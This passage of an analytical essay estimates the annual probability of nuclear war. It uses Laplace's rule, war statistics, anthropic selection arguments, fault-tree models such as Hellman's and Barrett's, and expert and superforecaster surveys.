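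| 0.4% | 73% | 33% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The first four rows all fit the record comfortably, yet the chance they give of a century without nuclear war ranges from almost certain to less than even. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a course handout, restates such figures as time horizons. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year is a 1,000-year horizon, which gives a newborn with a life expectancy of 78 years nearly an 8 per cent chance of living to see the war. Hellman compares this to living beside 1,000 nuclear power stations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure a year, and suspects that most people would not accept a horizon shorter than 10,000 years.

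Laplace's 1/79 is an average over many possible values of *p*, but the century formula treats *p* as a known constant, so putting 1/79 into it wrongly gives 72 per cent. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent a year. The average is 1.05 per cent, which the formula would turn into a 65 per cent chance of war over a century. But the chance is 10 per cent at the lower risk and 87 per cent at the higher, so the correct figure is the average of those two, 48 per cent.

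Laplace's prior handles this correctly if one updates it each year. The chance of no war is 78/79 in the first year, 79/80 in the second if the first was quiet, and so on up to 177/178 in the hundredth. When these fractions are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 78/178, or 44 per cent, so the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years is 56 per cent on this prior. The same correction lowers the Jeffreys figure from 47 to 34 per cent.

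*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who treat an expert's annual forecast as a known, fixed probability. In its more realistic example, doing so gives a 76 per cent chance of war in a century, while a model that lowers its estimate after each year without war gives 57 per cent. The correction is sound, but it applies only when the risk is uncertain. If someone knew that the risk was 1 per cent a year, no number of years without war would be a reason to lower that figure.

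### Years that differ and years that hang together

The annual risk of nuclear war has varied, and 1962 is generally thought to have been more dangerous than 1995. This variation has fairly little effect on the upper bound, which limits the total risk over the whole period; 3.8 per cent is roughly that total spread over 77 years. It affects the forecast more. If the risk was 30 per cent in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in every other year, the world would have had a 65 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war, which is quite compatible with the record. On the same figures, the chance of war in the next hundred years is about 37 per cent if they include one year like 1962, and about 10 per cent if they include none. Counting the years without nuclear war cannot show which to expect. It also ignores near misses, which are extra evidence about the dangerous years.

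Dependence between years is a more serious problem for the upper bound. The same leaders, alliances and weapons last for decades, so calm years tend to cluster. If a coin toss decided whether the risk of nuclear war throughout an era was 0.1 or 10 per cent a year, the average risk across eras would be about 5 per cent a year, which is above the upper bound. Yet a 77-year era would still pass without nuclear war 46 per cent of the time. In that case, the bound describes only the era that has just passed. The next era may differ because the last limits on Russian and American arsenals are gone and China's forces are growing.

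Governments have also learned to reduce the risk. The hotline, better locks on weapons and the end of airborne alerts suggest that a year in the 1960s was riskier than a typical later one. If so, an average over the whole period overstates today's risk. Graves argues the opposite, that the continuing spread of nuclear weapons makes any model with a constant or declining risk "probably wrong". No new state had acquired the bomb in the 13 years before he wrote that in 2019, and none has since.

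The spread of nuclear weapons so far also affects the upper bound. Today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs. Based on when each state got the bomb, the average since 1949 has been 21 pairs, or roughly 1,600 pair-years in total. If every pair were equally dangerous, the upper bound for the present would rise from 3.8 to about 6.4 per cent a year. That overcorrects, because some pairs, such as Britain and Israel, add very little risk. Learning lowers the risk while spread raises it, and we cannot tell from the absence of war which effect has been stronger.

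### What counts as the event

The calculation so far concerns nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. Estimating the chance of any use of a nuclear weapon in war requires deciding whether to count 1945. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event when the observation period was chosen to begin with it. Under that rule, starting from Hiroshima gives a 55 per cent chance of another use in the next hundred years. If the period starts instead with the first nuclear test, three weeks before Hiroshima, and the attacks on Japan count as one event, the same method gives 80 per cent. Whether 1945 belongs in the data is a historical question. The United States was fighting a world war and faced no possible nuclear reply. That is a good reason to leave 1945 out of a forecast about deterrence, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a forecast about attacks on countries without nuclear weapons.

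Laplace's rule gives odd results for larger events. No nuclear war has killed 10 million people either, so the rule puts the risk of one at 1.3 per cent, the same as for any nuclear war. It also gives 1.3 per cent for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia alone. These estimates can all be right only if every nuclear war would be between those two countries and kill at least 10 million people. It is more sensible to apply the rule once, to nuclear war of any kind, and then estimate what share of such wars would become catastrophes. There are no past cases from which to estimate that share, but if it were one in three, the risk of a catastrophic war would be about 0.4 per cent.

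Changing the starting date matters less. Hellman's handout dates the era of deterrence from about 1960, because before then there were too few weapons for "deterrence" to have its present meaning. That leaves 66 years, which gives an upper bound of 4.4 per cent and a Laplace estimate of 1.5 per cent.

### Two centuries of other wars

There is far more data on war in general than on nuclear war. In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a *power law*, in which small wars are common and enormous ones are rare, but much more common than a bell curve would imply. Clauset tested both ideas in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) and found that they fit the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91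 years on average. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the fitted power law implies that about 30 per cent of those reaching any given size go on to reach ten times that size.

Under such a law, the average can be far from typical. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, Clauset writes, one of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would stand about 17 centimetres high. Someone meeting these people one by one would pass long runs of tiny people before reaching a giant, and could easily mistake such a run for a trend.

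Clauset then asked whether the "long peace" since the Second World War is such a run. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He kept the starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the real list, and repeated this many times. In 62 per cent of these simulations, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. By this test, the long peace is unremarkable. The period of the two world wars is less typical, since only 11 per cent of simulations matched it.

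If the process that produces wars has not changed, Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War in any hundred years. He also calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Even a complete absence of large wars would have shortened that period by only a few decades, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled that out.

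Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 2,000 years of conflicts. They allowed for unreliable and missing records, and for the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive. They estimated that the true average death toll was well above the recorded average, because a short record usually misses the worst cases. They also found no trend in the time between very large conflicts. A long gap can easily occur by chance. If such conflicts came at random once a century on average, 70 years would pass without one about half the time. In *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Cirillo adds that a nineteenth-century writer had also thought war was in decline.

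These findings show that the data are compatible with no change, but they don't establish that nothing changed. Clauset concedes that 95 wars give his test little power and that it can exclude only a dramatic shift. His result also depends on counting wars and deaths in absolute numbers. World population has grown so much that dividing deaths by it nearly always produces a decline. He rejects that adjustment because a larger population in Canada would not make a war in Yemen bloodier. That is fair, but population surely has some effect on how large wars can become, as he accepts.

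### The reply that nuclear weapons changed the process

Defenders of deterrence can object that Clauset's large wars include some that nuclear deterrence was never supposed to prevent, such as those in Vietnam and between Iran and Iraq. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) notes that models like his also assume that a single process generates wars all over the world. Clauset himself suggests that peace among the mainly European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, leaving the global total unchanged.

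Other statisticians have found changes in the same kind of data. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used methods designed for data dominated by a few huge values. They found that the statistical properties of the series shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also reports a change-point in battle deaths, and adds the frequency of certain words in books to try to date it more precisely. This requires the strong assumption that the words and the wars changed together.

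Counting only wars between great powers gives the reply more support. Between 1823 and 1945 great powers fought each other in at least seven wars: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Austria against Prussia, France against Prussia, Russia against Japan, and the two world wars. That is about one every 17 years. They have not fought each other openly since Chinese and American troops did so in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. At the earlier rate, the chance of a 73-year gap would be only about 1.5 per cent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because people took an interest in great-power wars because they had stopped, and because such wars came in clusters. The gap is still reasonable evidence that something changed.

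The absence of war between major powers since about 1950 is much better evidence that something changed than that nuclear weapons caused the change. The years around 1950 also brought permanent alliances, the United Nations, rapid growth in trade and fresh memories of the worst war in history. Mueller thought those memories alone were enough to prevent another major war. Each of these factors would lead us to expect a decline in war starting at about the same time.

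Wars on the scale of the Second World War are too rare for their absence since 1945 to show much about whether nuclear weapons prevent them. Suppose one theory holds that nuclear weapons have made such wars impossible, and another that they still happen once every 161 years on average, as in Clauset's model. Going 81 years without one would be certain under the first theory and about 60 per cent likely under the second. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 62 per cent.

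The reply also limits the evidence its proponents can use. If nuclear weapons started a new process in 1949, the older wars cannot be used to forecast it. That leaves only the 77 years since, which are compatible with any risk from zero to 3.8 per cent a year. The change may also have affected the size of wars, not just their frequency. If nuclear weapons made great-power war five times rarer but twenty times deadlier, expected deaths would be four times higher, and the most likely record after 77 years would still be an unbroken peace.

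## Whether survival biases the record

If a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to study the record. Anyone who asks how dangerous nuclear weapons are will therefore find that no such war has happened, however dangerous the weapons are, so its absence might be no evidence of safety.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the Cold War name for deterrence between two states that can each destroy the other. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a blog post, reports that when someone credits MAD with keeping the peace, people object that success was the only result of the Cold War anyone could observe. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the record misleads us about nuclear risk.

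The objection describes an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. Sandberg's lecture notes, *Observer selection effects*, give a well-known example of a related bias. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald looked at where returning aircraft had bullet holes. He advised the armed forces to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

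### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) expresses the worry as a formula. *Anthropic* reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists, and the "shadow" covers past disasters that nobody could have survived to discover. In the paper's simplest model, *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it.

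Their example is a giant volcanic eruption with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Of 100 planets like Earth, fifty would have no eruption. The other fifty would have one, and people would survive on only five of them. People on five of the 55 planets still inhabited, or one in 11, would therefore find an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. In general, the share of survivors who find a catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*), and the true chance is higher by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. But the factor is never more than 1/*Q*. If humanity would survive a catastrophe nine times in ten, the correction is at most 11 per cent.

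"Anthropic Shadow" deals mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth. No geologist could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have wiped out our ancestors. The paper names nuclear war as a possible existential risk but does not apply its model of survival bias to nuclear war. It also notes that deep history usually contains little statistical information about dangers that people create.

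### Thomas's argument that there is no bias

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors can use the historical record much as they would any other data. He works through four cases, changing one detail at a time.

1. Jacob tosses a coin many times. If 40 per cent of the tosses land heads, he should conclude that the chance of heads is about 40 per cent.
2. Jacob's dog barks at some heads, with a known probability, but this time it never barks. The silence adds nothing once Jacob has counted the heads, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were.
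3. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her species. She studies Earth, where any eruption might kill everyone, and finds several eruptions but no fatal one. An eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark. The new detail is that the number of people who ever live depends on the results.
4. Jack lives on Earth and studies the same eruptions. Jill could have discovered a fatal one and he could not. But they know the same facts about volcanoes. Jack also knows that he is Jack, which is no likelier at one eruption rate than at another.

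So Jack should reason as Jacob does, and estimate that eruptions are about as common as they appear to have been.

On this view, the figure of 5.5 is correct for predicting what survivors will find when the true chance is known, but Jack has to infer the chance from what he has found. Suppose that the chance of an eruption is either one in two per period or one in 11, that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption, and that Jack finds two eruptions in 22 periods. Humanity's survival through all 22 periods favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Given that survival, the two eruptions favour the higher rate by about 15 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together the two facts favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, exactly as two heads in 22 tosses would for a coin with the same two possible chances of heads.

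Whether survivors are a biased sample depends on how they were chosen. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

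The third case is the most open to dispute, as Thomas acknowledges. He assumes that Jill should set her expectations by the known chances, as people do with coin tosses, even when the result changes how many people exist. Someone could instead start from complete ignorance of which person they are and ask how likely they were to find themselves here. The answer then depends on which rule they use for reasoning about their own existence, and philosophers have proposed two conflicting ones.

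### Two rules and a worked example

Under the *self-sampling* rule, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who actually exist, or from some chosen group of them. Under the *self-indication* rule, the pick is from all the people who might have existed, so your existence favours any hypothesis on which more people exist.

An example from an online debate shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons, with these made-up chances:

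| Outcome | If competent | If incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Nobody survives | 10% | 70% |

Suppose also that there are many worlds, that each outcome happens in the stated proportion of them, and that we sample from everyone alive today. You find yourself in a world where everyone survived.

With self-sampling, you ask what share of living people would find this. The share is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 98.6 per cent, if humanity is competent, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 90.9 per cent, if it is incompetent. These shares are nearly equal, so the probability of competence rises only from 50 to 52 per cent (98.6/(98.6 + 90.9)).

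With self-indication, you first count the living, who number 0.71 units if humanity is competent and 0.11 if it is not. This favours competence by 71 to 11. Multiplying by the shares above gives 0.7 to 0.1, or seven to one, which is a probability of 87.5 per cent that humanity is competent. Comparing 70 per cent with 10 per cent, without considering selection effects, gives the same answer.

The 52 per cent figure assumes that only the living count and that all the outcomes really happen somewhere, and anyone who relies on it has to justify both assumptions. If the group includes all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, self-sampling gives about 87 per cent. If there is only one world, and you set aside the outcomes with no survivors before comparing the two hypotheses, it gives 70 per cent. Self-indication has its own problem, since it favours crowded universes whatever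 astronomers find. But the higher figure, which is the ordinary answer, does not depend on self-indication, because Thomas reaches it another way.

### Nuclear war would probably leave survivors

The incompetent humanity in the example has a 70 per cent chance of killing everyone, which accounts for most of the gap between the two rules. A real nuclear war would be far less likely to kill everyone. Sandberg writes that a large one would kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and that smoke in the atmosphere could then prevent farming around the world for nearly a decade. One of the grimmest published estimates, by Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022, is that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger. Even then, a great many people would survive and know that a war had happened.

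Before any correction for survivors, the chance of the same 77 years passing without a war is *S* = (1 − *p*)⁷⁷, where *p* is the yearly chance of war. If a share *s* of people would be alive after a war, then under self-sampling the chance of finding oneself in a history without one is *S*/(*S* + *s*(1 − *S*)). The table gives the upper bound and Laplace's estimate recalculated with this formula.

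| Share of people alive after a war | Upper bound on annual risk | Estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 2.5% |
| None | No bound | 50% |

These corrections err on the large side, because they use the rule and the group that make selection matter most and assume that the population never recovers. Even so, a war that killed 19 people in 20 would only double the figures. The bottom row is a reason to distrust the rule itself. If every nuclear war killed everyone, a person who followed the rule would have to ignore 77 years without one and still put the chance of a war in any given year at 50%.

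The size of the surviving population may not be the right measure. A wrecked world would have fewer universities, and perhaps very few people with time to estimate the risk of nuclear war. Counting only people who estimate that risk would move the answer down the table and make the choice of group look even more arbitrary.

Survivorship bias cannot explain the absence of smaller nuclear disasters. If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro in 1961 without starting a war, almost everyone now alive, or someone much like them, would still have been born. The same would be true after a single nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons. The record on non-use and accidental explosions therefore needs essentially no correction for this bias.

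Some people make a different mistake and treat survival as the reason there was no war. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a forum post, compares this with explaining why King George VI had exactly five siblings. Anyone who knows that he had five must live in a world where he had five, but that doesn't explain why his parents had that many children. Likewise, someone who asks why a sprinkler soaked them learns nothing from hearing that a dry person would not have asked. One reader replied that historians on Mars would have reason to be surprised that Earth survived, while people on Earth would not. Thomas rejects this same distinction between Jill and Jack. In either case, an explanation of why leaders and officers held back still has to come from the crises themselves.

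### Sandberg's claim about near misses

Anders Sandberg, who introduced the anthropic shadow with two co-authors, later said that it makes little difference to estimates of nuclear risk. He was speaking on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). Sandberg put the uncorrected risk at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year. Asked whether correcting for the shadow would double it, he said it was "probably not even twice as high".

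Sandberg looked at when near misses happened. If near misses often led to nuclear war, and such a war would kill everyone, most histories that came close to war would have no survivors, and the people left should mostly remember calm. This effect should be strongest when arsenals were largest, because a war would then have been deadliest, so survivors should find few near misses at the height of the Cold War. Sandberg found roughly the opposite, and took this as a sign that near misses rarely lead to war.

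Suppose half of all histories include a serious crisis. If half of those crises end in extinction, a third of the surviving histories include a crisis. If 95 per cent end in extinction, fewer than 5 per cent of the surviving histories do. A remembered crisis is therefore evidence against a very high chance that such crises end in extinction, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Sandberg's lecture notes contain a fuller model, adapted from Hellman, in which the world moves at random between levels of tension and can never leave one state, extinction. Survivors looking back see more steps towards safety than the true probabilities would produce, especially in the distant past. Sandberg is more worried in the notes than in the interview. He writes that ordinary estimates of the risk may be too low, and that nobody can be certain how large the bias is, because it depends on the chance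 of the final step to war, which cannot be inferred from past events.

No derivation of the factor of two seems to have been published. In the interview Sandberg mentioned his paper on the subject, but the programme's notes link only to the 2010 article, which contains no near-miss statistics. His lecture notes discuss near misses but don't give the factor. He called the result "a very weak update" and thought mistakes were very likely in this kind of argument.

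The number of recorded false alarms is also hard to interpret, because more warheads on alert produce more false alarms whether or not war would be fatal, and the United States has released far more about some decades than others. Harmless alarms could not have killed the people who would record them, so a long list of them is compatible with strong selection against the few incidents that were really dangerous. Sandberg's figure is plausible, and the table above supports it on separate grounds, but the near misses alone cannot establish it.

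### How much to correct

People who say "if you'd died, you wouldn't be here" often have a better argument in mind, which is that a short safe record can't outweigh strong reasons to expect danger. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, gives the example of a friend who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and mistakenly calls it safe after a few months without an accident. Dynomight concludes that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower one's estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war.

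A careful reader could leave the ordinary estimate of the risk of any nuclear war unchanged or raise it by up to about 40 per cent, the correction that applies if the war would kill three-quarters of humanity. Doubling the estimate is a reasonable outer limit. The bias could be much larger only for a war that would kill nearly everyone, and only under the self-sampling rule. Estimating the risk of extinction as a share of the risk of any nuclear war avoids most of this problem. All these corrections are small compared with the effect of changing the starting assumption, which moved the estimate from 0.09 to 1.3 per cent a year on the same 77 years of data.

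## Risk models and expert forecasts

Researchers have tried two ways to improve on simply counting the years without nuclear war. Some build risk models that divide the path to war into steps, a few of which have happened often enough to count. Others ask specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate the probability. Most of the estimates lie between 0.05 and 2 per cent a year, and they vary partly because they describe different events.

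### How a fault tree works

Engineers use *fault trees* to estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened yet, such as the meltdown of a new type of reactor. They start from the accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, they multiply the probabilities. If any one of several paths would be enough, they add the rates. For a single path:

annual rate of the accident = rate of initiating events × chance that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed

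Suppose a warning system produces two serious false alarms a year, officers pass one in 100 of these to the president, and a president would order a launch in response to one in 50 of those. The expected rate of war is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004 a year, or one war in 2,500 years. This calculation can use data on false alarms even though nobody has ever launched in response to one, but someone still has to guess how often a president would launch. If the guess is one in five instead of one in 50, the rate rises to one war in 250 years.

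### Hellman's two estimates

In 2008 Martin Hellman published a tree for a single path, a crisis over Cuba that ends in a full-scale nuclear war. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, his course handout, explains the steps:

1. Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is 6 per cent a year.
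2. One of the three led to a crisis, so the rate of crises is a third of that, or 2 per cent a year.
3. The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10 to 50 per cent.
4. The chance that this use leads to full-scale war is also 10 to 50 per cent.

Multiplying these gives 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The only historical input is one Cuban crisis in 50 years, so the choice of events in the first two steps makes no difference to the result. If Hellman had found six possible triggers instead of three, the rate of triggers would have doubled, the share that led to a crisis would have halved, and the product of the two steps would still be 2 per cent. Hellman later merged them.

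Hellman estimated the other two steps by judgement. He relied on what Kennedy and his advisers said about the odds in 1962, but set aside Bundy's figure of one in a hundred because the Americans did not know about the Soviet torpedoes and tactical warheads. With Bundy's figure, the low end of the range would be 0.002 per cent. Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that is not about Cuba, but this is true only if his guesses for the last two steps are not too high.

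Hellman's usually quoted figure of 1 per cent a year comes from an argument by elimination in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, not from this tree. He rules out 10 per cent a year because the world would almost certainly not have got through 60 years at that risk. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 per cent as the nearest power of ten, which he takes to cover 0.3 to 3 per cent. The vast majority of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally asked agreed with both limits.

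The upper limit is sound, but the argument for the lower one fails. Hellman expects about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in 1,000 years and thinks it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war. If each had a one in 15 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one war would be 64 per cent, which fits his expectation, but the risk would be only 0.1 per cent a year. Nothing known about the 1962 crisis rules out a one in 15 chance. That 1,000 people agreed with the limit shows that it is intuitive, which is weak evidence that it is right.

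*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compared the nuclear risk before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is about 1 per cent a year before the invasion and 17 per cent a year during the war. The war continued for at least three more years without nuclear use. Even at 17 per cent a year, the chance of three years without nuclear use was 58 per cent, so the outcome is only weak evidence against the higher estimate.

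### A model of false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a war that the United States or Russia starts after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. Its fault tree follows the American sequence of warning conferences, which ends with the president. Barrett and his colleagues assume that in a crisis officers would need less evidence of an attack, and that an alarm nobody could explain in time would also count as evidence. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* adds that officers would treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack if they blamed it on the enemy.

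The less time leaders have to decide, the more likely it is that an alarm will still be unexplained when they do. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so most alarms are resolved quickly and a few take much longer. If the average is 3.5 minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/3.5). In a crisis, American leaders would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide about a missile from Russian territory, by which time only 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unexplained. For a missile from a nearby submarine, they would most likely have a little over three minutes, and 40 per cent of alarms would still be unexplained.

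The main inputs to the two fault trees rest on very different amounts of evidence:

| Model | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Crises over Cuba | 2% a year | One case in 50 years |
| Hellman | Crisis leads to nuclear use | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Hellman | Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian crises | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's estimates |
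| Barrett and colleagues | Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues | Alarms about possible threats | 43–255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Barrett and colleagues | Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same records |
| Barrett and colleagues | Leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | 33% on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Barrett and colleagues | Leader launches on a false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

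They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. About half of the risk came from calm periods. The median falls to 0.3 per cent if either leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times or both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

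The weakest inputs are the probabilities that a leader would launch. No leader has faced a full attack warning during a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm times, they counted the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as one occasion when a leader considered a launch and decided against it. Laplace's rule then gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. That seems too high for a president who receives a false warning on a quiet day, and nobody has shown that Yeltsin considered a launch in 1995. The model multiplies the launch probability by the estimates for all the earlier steps, so lowering the crisis average from 50 to 1 per cent would cut the crisis portion of the mean risk about fiftyfold.

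Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russia's procedures resemble America's, although the evidence suggests that Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. They acknowledge that some inputs are probably too high, but warn that the total could be too low because the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail. The result is most useful for comparing precautions, such as moving submarines, because an error in the launch probability affects the figures with and without the precaution in much the same way.

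In the model, halving the number of false alarms cuts the risk by less than half. Fewer alarms would start the sequence, but there would also be less evidence that the safeguards work, so the estimated chance that an alarm gets past them would be higher.

### Sixty incidents and no estimate

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, de Neufville and Barrett extended the tree to all 14 routes to nuclear war they could find. Six start with a real threat (a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis) that escalates either deliberately or by accident. Four start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorized detonation, a bomb built by terrorists, or an accident at home or abroad. The last four start with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a civilian or natural event, human error or a technical fault.

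They also compiled 60 historical incidents, which they thought might be the largest such collection. It includes the Second World War, because they define nuclear war as any nuclear attack by one state on another. They did not estimate a probability, since they thought an estimate would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong.

A short calculation supports that decision. The other 59 incidents, spread over 72 years, come to about 0.8 a year. If one such incident in 1,000 leads to war, the risk is 0.08 per cent a year, and if one in 100 does, it is 0.8 per cent. Historians disagree by more than this factor of ten about how close the incidents came to war. The list also covers conventional wars better than nuclear terrorism. The classification of incidents is uncertain too. Baum and colleagues put the alarm of November 1979 under human error because they accept the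 story of the training tape, but if a failed software test caused it, it might belong under technical faults.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk. It asked 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their forecasts.

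Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they divided the risk fairly evenly between that rivalry and four others: China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. Someone who holds both views and puts the overall risk at 5 per cent must expect a risk of 10 per cent if China invades and about 3.3 per cent if it does not. An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median forecast, which is surprising given how much attention accident theorists pay to such events.

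The survey also covered six precautions. The two most popular were:

- **A crisis communications network.** All nuclear-armed states would join a secure system that lets their leaders talk even after physical damage or a cyberattack. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 15 per cent.
- **Failsafe reviews.** Each nuclear-armed state would search its own forces for ways in which a weapon could be used by accident or mistake. The two medians were 20 and 10 per cent.

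Experts thought all six precautions together would halve the risk, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42 per cent. Neither group expected governments to adopt them. Experts gave the network a 15 per cent chance of being adopted, rising to 25 per cent if someone spent $500 million promoting it. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarizes a later article on the survey, adds that participants saw less value in two widely discussed reforms: a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and an end to the American president's sole authority to order a launch.

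On these figures, the $500 million looks worth spending despite the gap between 5 and 1 per cent. It would save at least 12,500 lives on average using the experts' medians (0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10 million), at about $40,000 each, and about 1,200 using the superforecasters' medians, at about $420,000 each. American regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million.

Few of the survey's participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East, though many of the risks they judged are in those regions. The survey also came out before the attacks on Iran and the end of New START, so the same people might answer differently now.

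### Estimates compared

Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about a nuclear attack of any kind. In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, asked 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament predicted whether nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts into a single estimate.

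| Source | Event | Estimate and period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, fault tree | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | Given per year | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, by elimination | Full-scale nuclear war | Given per year | 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russian war | Given per year | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Rodriguez | Any nuclear war | Given per year | 1.1% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russian nuclear war | Given per year | 0.38% |
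| Tetlock's experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 29% in 50 years | 0.7% |
| Lugar's experts | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
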